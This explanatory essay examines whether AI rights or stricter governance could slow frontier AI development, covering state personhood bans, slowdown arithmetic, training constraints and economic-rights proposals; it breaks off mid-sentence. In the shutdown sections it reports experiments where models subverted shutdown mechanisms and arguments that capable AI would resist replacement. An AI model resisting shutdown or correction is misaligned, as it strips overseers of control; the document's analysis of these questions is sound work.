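# Could AI rights or stricter AI governance slow the development of advanced AI?

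## What would AI rights and governance rules require, and what counts as slowing down?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies, called developers here, have the money and chips to train one. Two kinds of legal change could slow them down. AI rights would give legal claims to AI systems, either because a system might have moral status (it matters morally for its own sake and can be wronged) or because courts may want to hold a system accountable when it acts on its own. Governance requirements would instead put duties on developers, from publishing a safety plan to obtaining a licence. Supporters of both mostly have aims other than delay, which is a side effect whose size depends a good deal on which part of a developer's work the law affects.

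### How a developer makes a frontier model

Development starts with pre-training, in which engineers feed enormous amounts of text and other data to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Software changes the numbers step by step so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or a person scores each attempt, and software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff and outside evaluators then test what the model can do and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer often releases the model to a small group of customers first. Months or years later, the developer retires the model, usually to free chips for a successor, and stores or deletes its numbers.

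These stages overlap. While one model is being tested, its successor may already be in training, and the company's researchers may be using the unreleased model as a tool. A rule that adds a month to testing therefore delays that model's release by a month, but it delays the next model only if both need the same people or chips.

### Kinds of AI rights

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel describes the default as treating AI systems as property, which their owners may delete, monitor and modify at will. Welfare protections would limit what people may do to a system. Under one version he considers, modeled on the law on vertebrate animals, a developer would need a good reason to delete a system, and nobody could abuse one for fun. Those limits are mild, since a laboratory may still kill an animal in an experiment if it has oversight and a justification. But Schwitzgebel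 thinks that stronger protections, even partial ones, would seriously hinder shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification. Limits on modification matter most for delay because training modifies a system throughout, so their effect would depend heavily on how a statute defined "modification".

Economic rights are rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced systems should own property and enter contracts so that the legal system can hold them accountable. An AI agent with its own money has something to lose, and a judge could fine it or cut off its access to compute, the computing power it runs on. Such a right would not stop a developer from training a model. It could delay development only through its financial effects,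 for instance if investors put in less money because they expected the system to keep part of what it earned.

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, such as humans, whose rights the law recognises because of what they are. A legislature can abolish a company, and an AI system with the same kind of personhood could own a bank account but have no protection against deletion. Natural personhood would give it something like a right to life. Fictional personhood also raises a concern about who would pay for harm. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that owners could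 split their activity among many AI entities, each with limited liability and hardly any capital.

Mixed schemes are also possible. Schwitzgebel considers "credence-weighted" rights, under which a system with a 15 per cent chance of being a person might get a vote worth 15 per cent of a citizen's and pay an 85 per cent tax on its income. He finds "patchy" rights more workable. Under these, a system would have full rights in some domains and none in others, and it could be paused or modified without its consent after an official process. For a developer, going through that process would be much like obtaining a licence.

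### Kinds of governance requirement

Disclosure is the lightest duty. Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency requirements on developers of the most powerful AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*.

Testing and audit rules go further, because one party has to do the work and another has to check it. A Californian law of September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to remove that risk and submit to an independent audit, according to AP's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

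Under pre-approval, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority consents. Similarly, an American drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

Limits and halts ban an activity, either temporarily or permanently. Violating New York's law on companion chatbots for children, which the governor signed in October 2026, could lead to the chatbot being shut down and data being destroyed, according to AP. That would stop a product already on sale, while a halt on training would directly affect the development of the most advanced AI.

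Each requirement can generally delay development more than the one before it, though a demanding audit could easily take longer than getting a licence that an agency grants within a week.

### Where the law on AI personhood stands at the end of 2026

No jurisdiction appears to give an AI system rights of its own. Alexander, Simon and Pinard surveyed the law and found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has settled the question. Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run alone. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note this with alarm in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper against AI personhood.

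Some American states have moved in the opposite direction by banning legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the law's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot staff. The ban also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but exempts existing companies and municipalities (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise such personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

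Alexander and Caviola count four enacted bans, adding North Dakota (2023) and Tennessee (2026). The other two states forbid granting personhood outright, while these two take the less drastic step of defining "person" in their statutes. North Dakota's bill began as a prohibition, but legislators cut the prohibitory language before passing it, and Liebman reads the result as a general definition for interpreting statutes. Tennessee's law, which became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software programs and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

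Alexander and Caviola find similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The ones that had not become law were at very different stages:

- Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state is missing from Alexander and Caviola's September list of enacted laws. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies must not be able to shift accidents onto it.
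- Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from marriage, property, company leadership and liability, and would also oblige developers to put safety first in design, as Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, sets out. An April 2026 copy of the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page showed the bill in committee. In November its sponsor, Thad Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee, told News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before that committee was ready for a vote. Legislators have until mid-December.
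- Missouri's version had committee hearings in both chambers by March 2026. A lobbyist for the state's chamber of commerce told KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) that its unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment in the state.
- Kentucky has only a proposal. Representative Adrielle Camuel wants a law confirming that AI is no person and no shield against criminal liability, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported. It is a bill request for the 2027 session, according to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

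At the end of 2026, no AI system holds legal rights, so such rights cause no delay in AI development. The exclusion statutes barely change that because, as Alexander and Caviola point out, they take away rights that AI systems never had. They mainly affect judges, who in a common-law system could otherwise recognise an AI as a person in a lawsuit. A court ruling is the only route to personhood that doesn't need a political majority, and these laws block it in the states that have them.

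A vote of 94 to 2 suggests little support for AI rights in either party, so legislative majorities for them look far off. The science also gives legislators no strong reason to act. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

Two faster routes remain open. Alexander and Caviola note that the exclusion laws do not settle whether non-persons may run a corporation, so AI systems could gain economic rights through company law, without a statute on AI rights. The second route is welfare protection, which does not require personhood. An owner can go to jail for cruelty to a dog, even though a dog is not a legal person. On its face, Idaho's ban would not stop a legislature from making certain tests on AI systems an offence. The four states also do not include California,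 where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. If AI rights slow development in the next few years, it will probably be through a welfare rule that binds developers, which in practice would be another governance requirement.

### Four meanings of "slowing down"

People use the phrase for at least four different outcomes, and a law can produce any one of them without the others.

Slower research means developers make fewer advances per year because they run fewer experiments, train smaller models or lose staff and funding. Of the four, only this directly holds back the capabilities of the world's best models. Later release means a finished model reaches the public after its planned date, though the developer can still use it to build the next one. Slower adoption means hospitals, banks or schools take longer to put existing models to work. This can slow research after a lag by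 reducing revenue, but investors may well make up the lost revenue.

The fourth outcome, a change in what developers build, is often mistaken for a slowdown, although the pace may stay the same. New York's law forbids companion chatbots from telling a child that they are real people with emotions and from flattering the child. Complying takes some engineering time and changes how the product behaves, but it need not make the underlying model any weaker. The Missouri lobbyist's complaint is about a different effect, a change in where companies invest. If a company builds a data centre in Kansas instead of Missouri, Missouri loses the investment, but the pace of frontier AI development stays the same.

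### A one-off delay and a slower rate

Quantifying a slowdown requires a measure of progress. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

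A law that stops all progress for one month, after which work resumes at its old speed, causes a one-off delay. At 14 points a year, the frontier stays about 1.2 points (14 ÷ 12) below where it would have been, and the gap never grows. If a law instead lowers the yearly gain by 10 per cent, from 14 points to 12.6, the gap grows from 1.4 points after one year to 4.2 after three. In general, a standstill of *d* years at a rate of *r* points a year leaves a fixed gap of *r* × *d* points, while lowering the rate by a fraction *s* leaves a gap of *s* × *r* × *t* points after *t* years.

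| Time since the law took effect | One-month standstill | Three-month standstill | Rate 10 per cent lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 year | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 years | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 years | 1.2 points | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |

A slowdown by a fraction *s* sets progress back more than a halt of *d* years once it has lasted longer than *d* ÷ *s* years. A 10 per cent slowdown overtakes a one-month halt after ten months and a three-month halt after two and a half years. It would delay a level of capability due in three years by four months. A short halt can therefore matter less than a lasting paperwork requirement, provided that the requirement slows progress by a tenth, which would be a large effect for such a rule.

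Both calculations assume a linear relationship, but the actual slowdown could be smaller or larger. Researchers who cannot train for a month may spend it on analysis and better designs, and later recover part of the lost progress. But if each model helps to build the next, lost progress also slows work on later models, and the delay grows.

### Why the effect is so hard to measure

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, called the counterfactual, and the usual ways of estimating it work poorly for frontier models.

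One substitute is the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's estimates of it differ. An earlier page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gave about 15 points a year, using data from a somewhat different period. A difference of one point a year is about 7 per cent of the total, not far short of the 10 per cent drag in the example. The best score also jumps whenever a strong new model comes out, so a shortfall of 1.2 points could result from a law or from a release that slipped past the end of the month. Outsiders can usually score a model only after its release, so a later release and slower research look the same on the index.

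Another substitute is a comparison group, such as drivers in a neighbouring state that kept its old speed limit. Frontier AI has almost no comparison group because a few developers train the models and sell them everywhere. A Californian rule therefore affects the model that people use in Idaho. Legislators also tend to act when progress alarms them, so strict rules and fast progress occur together, which could be mistaken for evidence that regulation speeds AI up.

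The text of a law is also an unreliable guide to its effect. A duty to run a test that every developer already runs adds almost no burden, however strict the wording. A law can also have a larger effect than its text suggests. The Regulatory Review gives the example of the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to advocate gun control. The amendment did not prohibit research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years, because institutions took the amendment as a signal to avoid the subject.

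For a single model, comparing the developer's planned date with the actual one is the closest thing to a counterfactual. This comparison can mislead, because schedules often slip for technical reasons and a company that misses a date has some incentive to blame the regulator.

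## How could legal protections for AI systems delay research and training?

A law that protects AI systems slows development only if it stops or lengthens an essential step. Protections for finished models would mostly cost developers money, usually a little, but protections during training and testing could delay development by months or, in the extreme case, stop frontier development altogether. No such law exists, so nobody has measured these effects, and any estimate has to start from how developers work.

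### From the first training run to retirement

A model cannot consent to pre-training, because it does not exist yet. A legislature that wanted a check at this stage would have to let people decide on the model's behalf, probably through an ethics committee. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) suggests that activists might one day demand such committees for robot research, like those that already review experiments on vertebrates.

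The delay would depend on what the committee reviews. Suppose each review takes two weeks. A developer that spends months planning a large training run could get approval during the planning and lose no time. But researchers work out a model's design through long series of small experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. If each step in a ten-step series needs its own approval, the reviews add 20 weeks, compared with two weeks for a single approval of the whole series.

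By the time reinforcement learning starts, a model can at least answer when asked whether it agrees to more training, but that answer is a result of the developer's training. In *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can increase or reduce a model's expressions of distress through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores the model's outputs using people's ratings. A consent rule could therefore be meaningless if developers are allowed to train their models to agree, or it could end reinforcement learning altogether if developers must honor a refusal and are not allowed to train it away.

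The same objection to changing a model without its consent would also apply to smaller interventions. Xiao and colleagues warn that if a model can be harmed, feedback training becomes "reprogramming" of its values, and correcting a fact stored in the network becomes manipulation of its beliefs. Much of AI models' recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, so a strict rule against altering models would seriously hinder further progress unless it exempted training.

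Legal protections could also restrict safety testing. Evaluators often put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. Schwitzgebel compares this to *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero doesn't know that his home town is a television set, and argues that such tests would be unethical deception if the model were a person. Other tests threaten the model with shutdown. In Mint's *Humanity's choices on AI today will shape the future*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, cites more than 100,000 trials by Palisade Research, in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time. A limit on distressing tests could well forbid such trials, or at least running so many of them.

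Legal protections for AI systems would delay a model's release if they forbade a test that another law requires. The developer could not lawfully release the model until legislators amended one of the laws or someone found a substitute test. Without such a conflict, fewer tests would mean earlier releases. Audits could face the same conflict because independent auditors need to probe a model's internal states. Xiao and colleagues expect that companies could refuse them access on the ground that probing harms the model.

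After training a model, some developers publish its weights, the adjustable numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run a copy. The worry is that each copy might be another being that suffers. A ban on publishing weights would slow the universities and smaller companies that build on them, but would hardly slow the company that trained the model.

A developer that retires a model wants its chips back, and it can reuse them without deleting the model's file. A legal duty to keep the file would therefore cost little, but a duty to keep the model running would cost far more, by an amount that depends on how the law counts copies.

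### One individual or a million

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a "fission-fusion monster", an AI system that can divide and merge at will. It splits into a million copies, each of which claims unemployment benefit, and the next day they all vote for the same candidate. The day after that, they merge back into one system that keeps all their memories and payments.

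Giving each copy a full share rewards the system for copying itself. Giving all the copies one share between them is no better, because copies that want to stay separate would have to be poor or merge. Schwitzgebel thinks merging might resemble a death sentence. Hoel and Aguirre count the "swarm-like nature" of frontier systems as a reason against personhood. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that AI voters would quickly outnumber human voters.

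How much legal protections would delay AI research and training depends partly on what the law counts as an individual. A popular model is a single file of weights. Data centres run many copies of it at once, and each copy handles many conversations. If the file is the individual, the developer can protect it by keeping it in storage. If every running copy is an individual with a right to go on running, the developer can't take chips away from an old model to train or serve its successor. If every conversation is an individual with that right, reinforcement learning in its present form becomes impossible, because it involves starting a huge number of separate attempts, scoring them and ending them.

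Legislators could avoid most of the delay by counting files. But they would be choosing that method for convenience, because a file on a disk is about the least likely candidate for having experiences. Counting files also doesn't settle what to do about the slightly different versions that a developer saves during training and normally throws away.

### What voluntary protections cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted some protections that no law required. In August 2025 it let certain Claude models end a conversation in rare cases of persistent abuse. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Xiao and colleagues treat the ability to end conversations as an example of welfare research already affecting users.

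Ending conversations early and preserving model weights both seem unlikely to delay development much, though apparently no one has estimated the time lost to either. A conversation that ends early uses less computing power, and the user can start a new one. A rough calculation suggests that preserving weights costs little.

A model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy for a year costs 2,000 × 0.02 × 12 = 480 dollars. To answer questions, however, the whole model has to sit in the memory of the chips. That takes at least 15 high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice 16, since servers usually hold eight. At 3 dollars an hour per chip, running them all year costs 16 × 3 × 8,760 = 420,480 dollars, almost 900 times as much as storage. The storage and rental prices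 are round, illustrative figures, and real contracts vary a lot.

| What the developer must do | Chips occupied | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Store one retired model | 0 | $480 |
| Store 1,000 versions saved during training | 0 | $480,000 |
| Keep one copy running | 16 | about $420,000 |
| Keep 1,000 copies running | 16,000 | about $420 million |

The figures leave out staff, security, backups and the work of keeping old software usable, but storage would still be cheap at ten times the assumed price. Keeping one copy of every retired model running would take relatively few chips. Ten such models would occupy 160, while a developer trains its next model on many thousands. Only a right that covered every running copy would tie up enough chips to delay the next model.

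Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about compulsory protections, because a company that adopts protections voluntarily can choose the least burdensome ones. Anthropic has not promised to stop retraining its models or to ask for their consent before retraining them.

### Not building systems of unclear moral status

Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend a more drastic protection, an "Excluded Middle Policy" under which developers create only AI systems that clearly have moral status or clearly lack it. When a system's status is unclear, people could wrongly deny it and possibly enslave and kill beings who matter, or wrongly grant it and sacrifice human interests for a machine that feels nothing.

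Schwitzgebel later illustrated the first mistake with a system that costs 10 dollars a month to run and has a 15 per cent chance of being a person. Deleting it to save the money would be like accepting a one-in-six chance that somebody nearby dies in exchange for a streaming subscription.

He admits that the policy's drawbacks could be large. It might forbid some of the most advanced AI projects and limit how far the technology could advance until the science of consciousness makes a breakthrough. It would also need all the major companies and governments to cooperate, which he thinks unlikely. The Star's opinion piece *Is it time to start considering personhood rights for AI chatbots?*, written when ChatGPT was new, makes much the same proposal. It accepts that engineering would slow down while ethics and consciousness science catch up, but argues that preventing a moral catastrophe is worth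 "some delay".

"Some delay" is probably an understatement. If a system met one standard of personhood but not another, someone would have to settle which standard is right, and Schwitzgebel considers even a century optimistic for that. When the delay would start depends on where experts place the edge of the grey zone. The Star's piece suggests avoiding systems that combine a sophisticated model of themselves with large, flexible cognitive capacity. Frontier models already fit the second half of that description fairly well. If experts decided that they fit the first half too, the policy would amount to an indefinite halt; otherwise, developers could continue as before, perhaps for years.

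In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that software could multiply artificial suffering on an enormous scale. How many developers the moratorium would stop depends on how many knowingly risk creating consciousness. A company that studies whether its models are conscious and publishes its doubts takes that risk knowingly, while one that never looks into the matter can more easily claim ignorance. The rule could therefore discourage research that might end the uncertainty.

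Opponents of a long moratorium on sentient AI argue that it would also block advanced AI, because they expect sufficiently advanced AI to be sentient by default. Sentience seems to have evolved in animals as different as mammals and octopuses, so it is probably useful. Many theories of consciousness allow it to arise from a wide range of structures. Developers also train AI systems on human culture, which brings the conditions closer to those in which human minds develop. If they are right, a 50-year moratorium would deprive people of medicines and other technologies that advanced AI might have produced, and many would die earlier than they had to. Enforcing it would also require global surveillance.

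The same critics favour laws against abusing AI systems. They argue that society would probably adopt such laws after decades of deliberation anyway, so it might as well adopt them now and skip the wait. They add that if AI systems would suffer on balance even under good laws, society should never build them, which a temporary moratorium doesn't achieve.

The reply depends on AI systems becoming sentient by default. If consciousness requires something specifically biological, a well-drafted moratorium would leave most AI research alone and avoid the huge disruption. Targeted protections would be less disruptive only if they left training alone. A law against "abuse" that covered involuntary modification could stop as much work as the moratorium. The critics also overlook a reason to wait, which is that nobody can draft a good law against mistreating AI systems without some idea of what, if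 anything, hurts them.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping AI out of the grey zone by building "qualiaphobic" networks, which have minimal capability to host consciousness. They also argue that current networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. Developers could therefore presumably keep building similar ones, and the recommendation would cause delays mainly if a promising new design failed the standard. Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to register AI systems and make their decisions readable by humans in court. The readability requirement could be much harder to meet, because researchers still cannot fully explain why a large network gives a particular answer. Their proposal is directed against AI rights, but it could slow frontier development more than a right not to be deleted would.

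### The dispute over shutdown

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that demanding rights for AI would be a huge mistake. He said frontier models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that people would no longer be allowed to shut them down once they had rights. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, an essay updated in January 2026, quotes the interview. Hoel goes further and argues that loss of control is the purpose of rights, since they free their holder from other people's control. Suleyman, in Mint, expects that AI systems with enough independence will compete with humans for computing resources.

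Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system and stores its weights and current state so it can be restarted later. A kill-switch deletes it permanently. They ask what American law would do if a future AI system counted as a natural person with something like a right to continued existence. Courts already weigh one person's rights against another's, and they let the state detain people found dangerous through a fair procedure. Alexander and Simon find that the law would permit reversible suspension in almost every scenario that matters for safety, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They do not claim such rights for current language models or advocate building systems that would deserve them.

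They also question whether shutdown is easier when AI systems have no rights. Switching off a system without rights takes less legal paperwork, but an advanced system that expects deletion has a reason to resist. The Palisade trials fit both positions. Suleyman treats shutdown resistance as a reason to refuse rights, but the models that resisted had none, so refusing rights does not guarantee that an off-switch will work.

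Most of this dispute concerns safety. Whether people may stop a dangerous system and Hoel's fear that AI voters would disempower humans both have little to do with how fast developers build new systems. Protections against shutdown could still slow development indirectly, because a developer that could not switch a model off would have good reason to test it longer before release.

Legal protections for AI systems would slow development mainly if they kept developers from reclaiming their chips or changing their models. The first problem largely disappears if developers may suspend a model reversibly to save money, and not only for safety, because a suspended model occupies no chips. The second is harder to solve. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* argues that human rights law would allow people to take an AI system offline temporarily and fix its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people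 intend. But it calls for due process, including proportionality, a compelling societal interest and an appeal in which someone represents the AI. Repairing a dangerous flaw would meet that standard, though making a model better at writing advertisements might not, and developers modify their models largely for commercial reasons. If each such change could be appealed, progress would slow for as long as the rule lasted.

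### Does uncertainty favour established companies?

The economist Peter C. Earle, in an October 2026 article for The Daily Economy, claims that established AI companies profit from doubt about whether their models are conscious, and do best if the question is never settled. He expects licensing, limits on testing, audits and external review to follow once churches and governments take the possibility seriously. The companies would then become something like guardians of their models, he says, and would want newcomers to prove they are fit for that role.

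Earle's main evidence for a motive is a New York Times report of 29 September that Anthropic had spent months meeting religious scholars, under nondisclosure agreements, to persuade them that its models "think and feel". He adds that the company's cofounder Christopher Olah lobbied the Pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. If the reports are accurate, they show that Anthropic wants influential people to consider the idea, but not that it wants to keep competitors out. Earle cites no licensing proposal from the company, and a simpler explanation is that its leaders believe what they say.

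Other established companies also behave in ways the theory does not predict. Mint's *Machine mayhem* reports that Suleyman calls rights for AI a recipe for disaster, and that Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its AI to accept correction and shutdown and not to claim consciousness or legal personhood. Microsoft would have little reason to prohibit such claims if doubt about AI consciousness were so valuable to it.

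The court record suggests a different motive. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with the company's chatbot. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that product-liability law did not apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI also raised a free-speech defense when the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his suicide.

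Both companies invoked constitutional rights to avoid liability, though neither claimed rights for the AI itself. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, expect robot rights to shield the industry from accountability, as corporate rights have done. Xiao and colleagues imagine companies excusing a model's errors as its "authentic preference". If these critics are right, AI rights would relieve developers of duties and could speed up development.

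The effect Earle predicts can't be observed yet, because no country licenses developers on grounds of AI welfare. His reasoning about costs is sound but incomplete. A licence that costs 10 million dollars adds 1 per cent to a billion-dollar training budget but takes half the money of a start-up with 20 million. That start-up could not have trained a frontier model even without the fee, so excluding it would not slow frontier development at first. Any slowdown would come later, if the leading developers reduced their efforts because no competitor was catching up.

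### Rules that rest on trainable signs

Xiao and colleagues object to any policy based on AI welfare. The "bullshit" in their title is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for indifference to the truth. They take no position on whether AI systems have inner states, but they argue that the available signs of welfare can't track the truth, because developers shape both the model and the test. A developer can train a model to report distress or contentment, and a researcher can pick the measure that gives the preferred result. Training can also make a model satisfy any set of tests at once, whereas a person who lies on a questionnaire can't also change their stress hormones, brain scans and behaviour to match.

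There is also no outside feedback to correct mistakes about AI welfare. People lose money or get hurt when a safety measure fails, so somebody notices, but a welfare measure can fail with no visible effect. Xiao and colleagues conclude that restrictions on AI development should be based on harms that outsiders can verify.

This is a strong objection to the present measures, but under their standard an AI system that really did suffer would get no protection, because outsiders cannot verify its suffering. Schwitzgebel argues more generally that a law that demands high confidence before it protects AI systems will follow only the most conservative theories of consciousness, and that if a more liberal theory is true, AI systems may suffer for a long time before the law protects them.

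An unstated implication of the objection is that a welfare rule based on signs of distress would be easy to satisfy, and would hardly delay anyone, if developers can train those signs away. Legislators could respond by forbidding developers to train on the signs. To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to examine the data and scoring rules behind each model, possibly before training could continue.

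## Would property and contract rights for AI systems reduce investment or raise growth?

Developers pay for training because they expect to own what the trained model earns. If the law let the model keep its earnings, developers would lose most of that reason to invest, so economic rights could slow frontier development even without limits on training. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who made the best-known proposal for such rights, argue that the whole economy would grow faster if AI workers were free. The fall in investment follows from fairly simple arithmetic, but the growth claim depends on a comparison between AI systems and unfree human workers that only partly holds.

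### The proposal

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving economic rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can reason and carry out long plans at least as well as humans. Their argument is about preventing violent conflict, so it doesn't depend on whether these systems are conscious.

A company whose AGI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain a lot by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. A system that can plan would expect this and have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to shut it down. In Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic model, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Trade changes these incentives, because people might sell the system compute in return for a cancer cure, and both sides could expect many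 more such deals as long as neither attacked. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but nobody could enforce a general promise not to destroy each other, because there might be no one left to bring a lawsuit.

Salib and Goldstein think a right against arbitrary shutdown would not be enough by itself, because it makes the AI system better off only by making people worse off, whereas a contract benefits both.

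### Who would pay for training?

Developers now recover the cost of training a model by charging customers for its work. If the model owned its labour, it could work for someone else and keep the fee, leaving the developer to bear the training cost. Employers who pay for a worker's degree face a similar problem, and often require the worker to stay for a few years or repay the money.

Daniel Filan said in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of his podcast AXRP, that some proposals that sound favourable to AI would in practice work as pauses on AI development. His main example was a rule that developers must publish the weights of every model. He said few companies would spend heavily on training if they couldn't profit from the result, though he noted that Meta had done so.

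Salib largely agreed, saying that if Congress simply granted these rights to every system above some level of capability, companies would probably avoid building such systems or move to a country that let them own what they built. He added that developers might stop aiming for agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, because the rights would depend on it.

A law that gave rights only to AI systems above a capability threshold would be a partial pause. Developers could still improve models below the threshold, so at first the law would affect what they built more than how fast they built it. The slowdown would become serious once the capabilities customers most wanted to pay for triggered the rights. It could also begin before any model qualified, because investors deciding whether to finance a data centre for ten years would consider the risk of such a law.

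### A share of earnings for the developer

As a remedy, Salib suggests making the AI system owe its creator a share of its revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 per cent, until investors have received a fixed multiple of their money. He mentions a hundredfold return, modelled on the cap that OpenAI once placed on investors' profits. He thinks the system would find this a good deal, because otherwise nobody would create it.

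Suppose training a model costs 5 billion dollars and the developer expects it to earn 20 billion over its lifetime. The developer needs 25 per cent of those earnings to break even. With a 15 per cent share it would receive only 3 billion, so the project would not go ahead, even though the model would have earned four times what it cost to train.

| Expected earnings of a model that costs $5 billion | Break-even share | Developer's gain or loss at 15 per cent | Developer's gain or loss at 20 per cent |
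|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 25 per cent | –$2 billion | –$1 billion |
| $30 billion | 16.7 per cent | –$0.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| $40 billion | 12.5 per cent | +$1 billion | +$3 billion |
| $100 billion | 5 per cent | +$10 billion | +$15 billion |

In general, a 15 per cent share stops every project that the developer expects to earn less than 6.7 times its training cost, whereas under present law a project only has to earn more than its training cost. These figures make the scheme look better for investors than it is, because they ignore how long investors wait for their money. If the 20 billion arrives evenly over five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, it is worth about 15.2 billion at the start, and the break-even share rises to 33 per cent.

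A high cap matters less. A hundredfold cap on a 5-billion-dollar investment is 500 billion, far more than the developer would collect in any of these cases. A low cap could deter investment, because a few big successes have to pay for the failures. If the expected 20 billion is really a one-in-ten chance of earning 200 billion and otherwise nothing, an uncapped share of 30 per cent is worth 6 billion on average, enough to cover the cost. But if the law caps total receipts at five times the investment, the developer can collect at most 25 billion, which is worth 2.5 billion on average, and the project stops.

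Salib points out that OpenAI's cap on investor returns did not seem to deter investors. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, which suggests that even a generous cap becomes a burden when a company needs to raise very large sums.

Filan notes that a revenue share also works as a tax on the model's transactions, though the tax ends when the cap is reached. Salib accepts that it would prevent some deals. A high share therefore protects investment but discourages trade, and legislators would have to choose a rate without knowing what future models will earn. The developer and the model could hardly negotiate the rate themselves, since the model doesn't exist when the developer needs the money.

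### The case that free AI labour raises growth

The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of Goldstein and Salib's economic argument, compares an economy of company-owned AGIs to slavery and serfdom. Those systems often made owners rich, but they made everyone else poorer, and Goldstein and Salib expect unfree AI labour to do the same through four mechanisms.

Property and contract rights could raise growth by encouraging AI systems to work harder and to innovate. Workers have a reason to do extra work if they keep what it produces, while unfree workers do as little as they can get away with. The same incentives would apply to an AGI with goals of its own. It would also have little reason to innovate if its owner could take every invention. The effect on innovation probably matters most for growth, because economists' models predict explosive growth only if AI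 systems do research, particularly research on AI.

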